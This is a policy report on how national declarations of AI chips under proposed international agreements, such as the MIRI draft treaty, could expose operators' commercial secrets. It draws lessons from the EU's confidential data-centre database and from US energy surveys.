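# Protecting Commercially Sensitive Information in National Declarations of AI Computing Power

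## What is a national compute declaration?

A national compute declaration is a state's formal statement, made under an international agreement, of the AI chips on its territory. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed agreements under which governments would restrict the most dangerous kinds of AI development. In most of these proposals, each government first tells the others what hardware it has, and the others then check that the declaration is accurate.

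Most of the declared hardware belongs to companies. A government can declare only what it learns from them, and a company would normally keep the number of chips at each site secret from its competitors. So a declaration detailed enough to satisfy a suspicious foreign government may also reveal enough to hurt the companies it covers.

### Why start from chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the number of arithmetic operations in an AI training run. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt to the race towards superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues use operations as a proxy for a model's abilities because, they argue, nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Their treaty would ban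 runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors could not enforce these limits without knowing which machines could perform the operations.

Chips are easier to account for than other ingredients of AI. They are expensive and specialised, and fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers electricity and algorithms as alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little space that inspectors would have to intrude much further to track them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry with nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping inspectors use to track uranium and plutonium, and rates the registry feasible in the near term.

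Factory records help with new chips but are much less useful for the millions already in use. As of late 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the existing stock (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Declarations are meant to fill that gap. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include a chip location registry. In the scheme the paper describes, most existing chips come under control through the declarations that states make when they join.

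Counting data centres may not be simpler, because the world has tens of thousands of them, as Scher and Thiergart note. Only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

Chips also differ in speed, so a plain count would mislead. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with one Nvidia H100. The MIRI draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip with half that speed counts as 0.5. Memory also matters for AI work, though Scher and colleagues think it matters less than speed.

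### From operator to verifier

Treaties bind states, but firms hold the chips, so the firm that runs a data centre (the operator) must first report its figures to its government, which then declares them under the treaty. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. This requires a national law, and there are precedents. The United States passed an act in 1998 to make American firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

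The national authority collects the operators' figures and submits them in the state's name. The state is then responsible for them, including any that an operator got wrong or made up. Baker and colleagues warn that outsiders who discover a violation must work out whether to blame the company or its host government. They suggest that if the government had a duty to report the breach and failed to, that could point to complicity, since a government should normally notice a breach on its own territory before foreigners do.

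Finally, the verifier is the other state or international body that checks the declaration. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit the declared data centres and check that a random sample of the declared chips is there. They might also leave cameras to detect chips being moved out between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do all this with present technology, but that the politics would be hard because few governments would welcome foreign inspectors into their data centres.

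### The register in the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft gives a detailed example of what a state would have to declare. It applies to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents that share a site, are connected by fast links or work together on the same task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab would have. Scher and colleagues chose the number based on training time. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold at which training is banned.

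Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would give its register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. For all AI chips in covered clusters the register must contain

- the location,
- the type,
- the quantity,
- "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and
- the associated interconnects, meaning the links that carry data between chips.

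An inspector needs the location to visit and the type to convert a count into H100-equivalents. Serial numbers let her check that two sites are not showing her the same chips on different days. Interconnects matter because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. The owner's name is not on the list, but it could often be worked out from the address. Every field reveals something about the firm.

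States would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the inspectorate's approval, except in emergencies. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until the inspectorate certified their destruction. The register would therefore be more like a running record than a periodic count. Anyone with access to the transfer notices would know about an operator's planned transfers two weeks in advance.

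The inspectorate would answer to an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China, each of which would also run its own checks. According to MIRI's summary, a separate article requires the inspectorate to protect its information from unauthorised access. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan.

### The position at the end of 2026

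As far as public reporting shows, no agreement in force in early December 2026 requires a register of this kind. Governments have begun to make deals on other AI issues. In September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

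Also in November, ten states including the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. None of these deals, as reported, includes a count of chips.

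National export controls are probably the closest existing system to a compute declaration. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined how the United States could, within about a year, check whether exported chips stay where their licences allow. They think the same methods could help to monitor a future international agreement. MIRI suggests a gradual path in which the United States and China would first track chips at home and share a little information, then periodically disclose some of their hardware to each other, and only later negotiate binding limits.

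### An invented country

Take an invented country with two regions, North and South, and five operators. It has joined an agreement that caps its total at 1,100,000 H100-equivalents. (The cap is part of the invention. Article V of the MIRI draft makes states declare their chips and open them to monitoring, and sets no national ceiling.) The true figures, in H100-equivalents, are these:

| Operator | North | South | Both regions |
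|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 120,000 | 420,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 160,000 | 260,000 |
| C | 0 | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| D | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| E | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total** | **420,000** | **580,000** | **1,000,000** |

The country is under its cap with 100,000 to spare. (That A's holdings equal the total for North is a coincidence.)

Baker and colleagues describe the verifier's job as checking that declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true. If the country declares 300,000 H100-equivalents for A in North and inspectors find only 260,000 there, the declaration is incorrect. A declaration is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose instead that C runs another, undeclared site in South with 150,000 H100-equivalents. Every line of the table would still match what inspectors find at the declared sites, but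 the country would be 50,000 over its cap.

Of the two, completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors can count chips at a declared site but don't know where to look for an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Eleven secret sites of 10,000 each would put the invented country over its cap, and the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 is far below what satellites could detect.

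Ownership records also narrow the gap. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would put a useful limit on how much anyone could be hiding, but a million chips about as fast as an H100 would still equal the invented country's entire stock.

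### What the chips are, and what they do

A compute declaration covers only the existence of the chips, not their use. The table doesn't show, for example, whether E's 20,000 chips in North are training a new model or answering questions for a bank's customers. Baker and colleagues would have the owners and users of large clusters declare which clusters they own and, separately, how they use them. The MIRI draft has a similar division. Article V covers the register of chips, Article IV requires a report, with all the training code and data, before any training run above 10²² operations, and Article VII covers checks on how chips are used. In practice, the hardware can give some indication of its use, since very fast interconnects suggest that a cluster is there for training.

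Baker and colleagues judge declarations of ownership to be less sensitive than declarations of use. Declarations of use would contain an AI company's core property, including its algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could use directly. A list of data centres is less immediately useful to a competitor or an adversary. Baker and colleagues consider the possibility that an enemy would use the list to choose military targets, and reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations of ownership do seem less sensitive, but a chip count can still be worth hiding. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that technology for protecting declarations of use could also protect declarations of ownership, if states wished.

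### Secret from whom?

An operator that asks for confidentiality may be more worried about rival firms than about foreign governments. B may not mind a foreign inspector knowing about its 160,000 H100-equivalents in South, as long as A doesn't find out. Rival firms have no right to see a declaration under any of these schemes, but they could learn its contents from a leak or from a government that shares information with its own industry.

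Foreign governments are the audience a declaration has to convince, so some of them, or inspectors acting for them, must see enough to believe it. The declaring state has its own reasons to limit what they see, apart from the interests of its firms. According to Baker and colleagues, negotiators in past arms control cared most about leaks that would endanger national security and less about trade secrets. AI may shift those priorities somewhat, because private companies own so much of the hardware.

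The firm's own government ordinarily sees everything, because it collects the figures, and it may also tax the firm, regulate it or buy from its competitors. A custodian, a body trusted to hold the detailed records and release only what the rules allow, could collect the figures instead. Some cryptographic methods could hide an operator's figure even from the state making the declaration. If a company has data centres abroad, a foreign government collects the figures for them, so the categories of collecting government and foreign government overlap.

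Publishing a declaration discloses it to every other audience as well as the public. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, the register goes to the inspectorate. The article also provides for sharing information among the parties, but it does not require publication. Under those rules, the public and rival firms would officially learn nothing, but the invented country's government and an inspectorate that answers to Washington and Beijing would both have an operator's sites and chip types on file.

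## What could rivals and foreign governments learn from one?

A competitor who obtained the full register entry for a data centre could work out roughly what the site cost, how large a model it could train and how quickly its owner was buying chips. Some of that is public already, because AI data centres are huge buildings that need permits and a lot of electricity. So the damage a compute declaration could do depends on how much it reveals beyond what outsiders can already estimate.

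### What each field gives away

Chip count and type together give a site's computing capacity. For example, if operator A's 300,000 H100-equivalents in North each achieve 40% of their rated 990 trillion operations per second, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, the site could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is about 900 times the size at which the MIRI draft would ban a run. A rival could judge from the interconnect field whether the chips could work together on one run.

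Serving capacity is harder to infer because it depends on the models' size and how heavily people use them. Estimates for OpenAI give a very rough ratio of computing power to users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to serving its users, who number around a billion. At that ratio, A's site in North could serve roughly 340 million people if it did nothing else.

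Anyone with the same two fields can also estimate the cost. They can look up how much power each chip model uses, multiply by the number of chips, and then multiply the total by a cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of "IT power", the power that the computing equipment itself can draw. Of this, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works.

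A rival who knew only a data center's power supply could badly misjudge its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 10% more power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis but has 26% less computing capacity. This is probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI mainly uses Nvidia's.

Foreign governments would have their own uses for the type field. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group and doesn't explicitly model how many Nvidia chips smugglers have brought into China. A correct Chinese register would resolve both uncertainties. Serial numbers might also let American investigators trace a smuggled chip back to the distributor that sold it. That possibility would give a government with such chips on its territory a motive to leave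 them out of its declaration.

The MIRI register has no field for delivery dates, but the 14-day transfer notices would reveal them approximately. Firms compete for each new generation of chips, and the notices would show who was getting them first. If every state filed a register, someone with access to all of them could add up the new Nvidia chips and estimate the company's quarterly sales, perhaps before Nvidia reported them.

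Power and floor space are not in the MIRI register either. A verifier might still want them, because a building with far more power than its declared chips need could be hiding others. For a rival, the same gap is a sign of planned expansion. DIGITALEUROPE's *response to the public consultation on a reporting scheme for data centres* (2024) argues that even a simple count of racks is risky. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a European trade association for technology firms, competitors could use it to work out what hardware a cloud provider runs and what services it sells. (The association was commenting on an EU energy-reporting scheme, which the next section covers.)

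A declaration that listed chip owners or users hall by hall would show whom an operator serves and how much each customer takes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Which AI company uses a particular building is often secret, and Epoch AI's analysts sometimes can't find out even when they know everything else about the site. DIGITALEUROPE also points out that tenants in a shared data centre would have to give confidential figures to their landlord, another business and possibly a competitor.

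### Two declarations, 90 days apart

Repeated updates add the pace of growth. Suppose the invented country's table shows its latest register, and that B has obtained A's entry for North from both this register and the one before it. (The newer chip and the power figures here are invented, but realistic.)

| A's site in North | Previous register | Latest register |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 240,000 | 240,000 |
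| Newer chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each | 0 | 24,000 |
| **Total in H100-equivalents** | **240,000** | **300,000** |

The site grew by 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 25%, in 90 days. If it kept growing by 25% every 90 days, it would double in a little over nine months. B could use serial numbers to check whether A bought the 24,000 newer chips or moved them from South.

If each newer chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the 24,000 need 48 megawatts. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the equipment cost about $1.25 billion. If B received 8,000 of the same chips in the same period, it now knows that the supplier sent A three times as many, and can bring this up in its next negotiation.

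B can also combine the register with public records. Suppose a local permit shows that the site can supply 500 megawatts to its computing equipment. The H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, need 336 megawatts and the newer chips need 48, which leaves 116 unused. That would power another 58,000 newer chips, or 145,000 H100-equivalents. The country has only 100,000 H100-equivalents left under its cap, so B can conclude that A has built for more growth than the agreement allows all five operators combined. B might then start lobbying for its own share of what remains.

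### What outsiders can already estimate

Epoch AI's database covers 96 data centres, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. As of 3 December 2026, its analysts estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing.

The analysts usually hear of a site from the news, a company announcement or a third-party database, then look for it in satellite images. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by the cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and work out the IT power from that. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs to get the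 number of chips.

Permits reveal much of the rest. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so developers normally need an air-quality permit. The application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner of the facility. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity, which gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

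Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In the two cases where it could check its estimates of cooling capacity against a known figure, they were almost exact. But at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans visible from outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Chip counts are less certain than power estimates because the analysts usually have to guess the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

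Outsiders can also estimate a company's computing power from company accounts and supply-chain data. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among those customers, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. The estimates still have wide margins of error. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% range for the computing capacity used by Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range for OpenAI, which has published its total power capacity for three successive years, is 1.25 to 2.2 million. Competitors may have better estimates, since the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data-centre model that also uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center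 Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

An outside estimate of the power used at A's site would not reveal the 48 megawatts that A added. The site's chips need 384 megawatts, and an estimate with Epoch AI's usual error could be anywhere between about 270 and 540. Comparing two images of the same site should work better, because a flaw in the cooling model would affect both, and a new row of chillers is easy to see. But if A put the 24,000 chips into a hall that already had its cooling, nothing would change on the roof.

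A declaration would reveal little new about the location or rough size of the largest sites, but a lot about chip types, the timing of purchases and smaller sites.

### Four kinds of harm

An operator's most obvious worry is losing its lead over rivals. A rival that knows what the operator will be able to train next spring can match its computing purchases or bring forward a product. But this information quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a count from a year earlier would have been about a quarter of the true figure. Recent updates and transfer notices are therefore much more useful to a rival than an old register.

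Suppliers and customers could also use the figures. Epoch AI notes that companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy from Nvidia, and it assumes that the largest cloud companies pay less than the average customer. Someone who knew exactly how many chips a firm had received could compare that number with the firm's published capital spending and estimate the price per chip. The estimate would be rough because the accounts don't separate spending on chips from spending on buildings, but smaller buyers might find it useful. A cloud customer who learned that its provider had just installed 24,000 chips might hold out for a discount.

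Capacity figures can also make collusion easier. Cloud companies could keep prices high if they all held back on expansion, but each would be tempted to expand quietly, and a regularly updated register of everyone's chips would reveal any that did. The market is already concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

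Exchanging such data can breach competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits coordination that restricts competition, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines count current and future production capacity as commercially sensitive. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on an exchange that let British tractor suppliers see one another's sales through data from official registration forms, even though nobody had shown that the suppliers fixed prices.

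US courts mostly judge exchanges of information by their likely effects. Until 2023, the US agencies had a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs in health care, which lawyers in other industries used as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25%. Even the invented country's national total would fail this test, because A accounts for 42% of it.

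A firm that reports its chips because the law requires it to isn't conspiring with anyone, so the declaration itself would probably be lawful. The danger would come from letting operators see each other's entries.

Lastly, a list of sites could help an attacker choose targets for a missile strike, sabotage or theft. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the register would also reveal smaller sites and show which sites hold the newest chips. Publishing the transfer notices seems riskier than publishing the addresses, since the notices would give two weeks' warning that a very valuable cargo was about to move.

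This exposure is partly deliberate in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into declared facilities so that other parties could disable them if a state broke the agreement and refused to stop. They also cite a precedent for keeping the facilities' locations from the public. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms in a classified agreement.

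### What developers ask local officials to hide

American developers have been requesting secrecy from local governments through non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) cites a survey by the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague that found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 data-centre projects in Virginia.

Data center developers give several reasons for asking officials to sign secrecy agreements. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, that news of a company's interest in a site can affect land prices and give competitors an insight into its business plan. In Saxena (2026), *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, a consultant to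 developers gives a similar list of what they want to protect: the sites under consideration, possible tenants, financing and engineering plans. The chief executive of Applied Digital, a listed developer, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public that a planned campus is inside information under securities law, and that officials who didn't know the rules might break them by accident. The same would presumably apply to officials handling a register of listed companies' chips.

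Some of these secrets don't last long. A county commissioner in Pennsylvania told Huangpu that the only confidential thing he learned under his NDA was that Amazon would use the data centre, and that everyone knew this once the deed was recorded. In Louisiana, West Feliciana Parish used no NDAs for a $10 billion data centre and put the water and power agreements, the appraisals and the signed contract on its website.

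In 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to restrict such NDAs, but by 21 August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data-centre transparency measure, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. Business groups opposed the bills.

Pennsylvania's governor banned non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for data-centre projects at the agencies he oversees, Michigan Public reported in August. The state's House had also voted 171 to 31 to limit a tax exemption to data centres that pledge not to use NDAs, but the bill was still in the Senate when Huangpu wrote.

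The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), a committee version of a data-centre bill, would have barred agencies from signing agreements that kept certain information from the public. The version that the governor signed in May contains no such ban, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Florida's development agencies can keep a company's site plans confidential for 12 months, but the new law no longer lets them extend this by another 12 months for data centres, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

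The bills' supporters have generally made exceptions for trade secrets. A Wisconsin bill that failed in March exempted agreements meant solely to protect them, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In North Dakota, an amendment to a proposed ban on NDAs for industrial projects would still allow NDAs for information that state law already makes confidential, according to News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*.

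Several companies moved faster than the legislatures. Saxena reports that Microsoft gave up NDAs with local governments in March, Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI made the same pledge in November but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. The pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Still, they suggest that these companies decided hiding a site from its neighbours wasn't worth the public anger it caused.

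An NDA and a chip register also apply at different times. Developers want secrecy most while they are still comparing sites and buying land. A register would list chips that are already in a building, by which time the land deal is done and the neighbours know about the project. Of the details developers ask officials to hide, a register would be most likely to expose the tenant's identity.

### How sensitive is a list of chips?

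Baker and colleagues rank declarations of ownership as less sensitive than declarations of use. They add that states could reduce the risk of attack by deterring attackers and shielding the sites. They also consider a registry of individual chips helpful for verification but not strictly necessary, so a less detailed declaration might be enough.

DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, wanted site-level figures kept confidential. It argued that each indicator reveals more when published alongside the others, and that data on electricity use and network traffic could show attackers which sites matter most. The association represents the firms that would have to report, and its response gives no example of a competitor or an attacker using such data. But its point about combining figures is sound, as B's use of a permit and two registers shows.

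The two positions are compatible. Baker and colleagues compare ownership with use, and they assume that firms would report in confidence. DIGITALEUROPE compared disclosure with no disclosure, and it feared that the rules would let some governments publish figures for individual sites. A chip count can be far less valuable than a stolen model but still very useful to a competitor. Baker and colleagues' ranking seems right for a single declaration that gives only locations and approximate totals. It is less convincing for the full MIRI register, which includes chip types, serial numbers, 90-day updates and advance notice of transfers.

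DIGITALEUROPE also worried that competitors and campaign groups could request the data under freedom-of-information laws. It wanted a clear legal basis for refusing these requests and all site-level data deleted within two years. Deletion would be awkward under a compute agreement, because a verifier who discovers a hidden site may need the old registers to work out when the chips went missing.

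## What happened when governments asked firms for similar data?

DIGITALEUROPE wanted a legal basis for refusing requests for site-level data, and the EU created one in March 2024. Every figure a data centre reports to the EU's database is now confidential. Two years later, only about a third of the data centres covered by the law had reported anything.

The database is probably the closest any government has come to collecting compute declarations. American officials have also sought similar data several times since 2021. They surveyed energy use at crypto mines and data centres, asked chip makers about their stocks and customers, and proposed a quarterly report on large computing clusters.

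### The European database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres to publish information about their energy performance, except for trade secrets. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to set up a database and work out the details. It did so in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which covers any data centre whose computing equipment has a rated power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 360 H100s, which is above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 but still low enough to include fairly small sites.

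Operators report each site's name, owner and operator, municipality, opening month, floor area, the power rating of its computing equipment, its energy and water use, and some measures of server and storage capacity once a year. They don't report chip types or serial numbers. But the exact power rating would still help a rival, who would otherwise have to estimate it by counting cooling units in satellite images.

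Each member state can see the figures for its own territory, and the European Commission can see all of them. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals, which the Commission presents on an online dashboard.

The regulation also addresses DIGITALEUROPE's concern about colocation data centres, where customers install their own servers in an operator's building. The operator may collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system, so it can report for the whole building without necessarily learning which customer uses what. This anonymity would work poorly in a building with only two customers, since each could subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's.

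### How the secrecy clause got in

In December 2023, the European Commission circulated a first version, *first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (2023). It already limited publication to national and EU totals. It had no rule for what officials should do if a journalist or neighbour asked for one site's figures, so they would have had to decide under the EU's general laws on access to documents.

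Article 5(5) of the final text requires the Commission and the member states to keep all figures for individual data centres confidential. It also classifies these figures in advance as information that affects the operators' commercial interests, which is a ground for refusing a request for access under both of the EU laws that the article cites.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced the clause to comments that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE sent the Commission in early 2024. Both had proposed the same new article, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, published the story in April 2026 with partners including the *Guardian* and *Le Monde*. A Microsoft spokesperson told the reporters that the company supports more openness about data centres while protecting confidential business information, and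 DIGITALEUROPE didn't respond.

The Commission denied the accusation the same day. According to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*, Commission spokeswoman Anna-Kaisa Itkonen acknowledged that it had used parts of stakeholders' proposals but denied that it had copied them verbatim. She said the Commission had always intended to respect business secrets.

The Commission is right that its first draft already kept individual figures out of its own publications. But if a citizen had requested one site's water use under that draft, an official would have had to find a reason to refuse. The clause in the final text provides a reason for every field, including the building's name and the month it opened, which could hardly be called trade secrets.

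### The Aarhus objection

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The convention lets governments withhold commercial secrets, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and take the public interest into account. They can't use it to withhold emissions information that is relevant to protecting the environment.

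The scholars mainly object that the clause covers everything. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, considered the clause a clear violation. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades.

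A defender of the clause could reply that it establishes only that disclosure would harm commercial interests, and that the two access laws still let a strong enough public interest override that harm. In practice, the Commission left little room for such an override. In early 2025, according to Schmidt and Joyner, a senior official emailed national authorities to stress that they were obliged to keep all individual figures confidential.

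Whether the objection applied to a compute declaration would depend on which fields the declaration contained. Electricity and water use are plainly environmental information, and fuel burned in backup generators comes close to emissions data. A list of chip types and serial numbers is much harder to classify as environmental information. The United States and China haven't joined the convention, but most European countries have. A European government that added power and cooling figures to its declaration might therefore find it hard to promise operators complete secrecy.

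### Who reported

According to Commission figures cited by Schmidt and Joyner, about 770 data centres had reported by April 2026, or 36% of those eligible, which implies about 2,100 eligible sites. The Commission considered 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the unreliable data was spread evenly across the sites, the database had reliable data for about 29% of eligible data centres.

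The percentage of sites that report is a poor guide to the share of capacity reported. Suppose each operator in the invented country has one site in each region where it has chips, for a total of eight sites. If three reported, the rate would be 37.5%, close to the EU's. The government would know about 630,000 of the country's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents if the three largest sites reported, but about 150,000 if the three smallest did.

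People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if it published each site's figures. This fear is the main argument for the clause, but almost two-thirds of the data centres hadn't reported even with full confidentiality, which makes the argument less convincing.

Some operators may have failed to report for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. They may have expected no penalty for not reporting, or had trouble producing the figures. For the first reporting round, the regulation let operators leave out certain measurements for technical reasons. For the first two rounds, colocation operators who couldn't get server and storage data for the whole building could report what they had and estimate the percentage of the computer-room floor it covered. In March 2026 the Commission proposed dropping the questions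 on data traffic, partly because they had caused difficulties for some parts of the industry.

### Labels for individual sites

The European Commission's March proposal, *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), would make the first real exception to the clause. The database would generate an electronic label for every data centre that reports, and anyone could look it up. The information on the label would be public in the form shown there, and all other figures would stay confidential. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection would not have to report.

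In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause, which they called unlawful (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They sent their letter to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall. Pollet (2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*) described the group as mostly Greens. The Commission had already signalled that it meant to keep the clause largely intact.

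A revised draft followed on 2 July. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each label would grade a site from A to G on two measures. The first is power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A ratio of 1.15 or less gets an A, and one above 1.90 gets a G. The second is litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing. The label would also cover where the site's energy comes from, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat to its neighbours.

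Both grades are fairly safe to publish because they are ratios. A site with a ratio of 1.2 could draw one megawatt or five hundred. Neighbours would learn from the grade whether the site wastes water, but not how much it uses, which is what some of them most want to know.

The European Commission published the final version, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in 2027. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still complained in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that the scheme neglected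 technical and regional differences.

The European Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). An operator with an inefficient site therefore has a reason to withhold its data even if a clause guarantees confidentiality, because the regulator itself will see the figures and may use them to write stricter rules. Operators under a compute agreement would also have a reason to misreport if negotiators used the first declarations to set national caps, although they might be tempted to report too many chips.

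### American energy surveys

In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, used emergency authority to start a compulsory survey of electricity use by cryptocurrency miners, skipping the usual months of public comment. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued in February. According to a later summary by Kearney of Reuters, they argued that the survey was rushed and invasive. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey within days.

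The EIA settled on 1 March. It abandoned the emergency survey and promised to go through normal public comment if it tried again. It also agreed to destroy any answers it had already received, which left it with no data from the survey.

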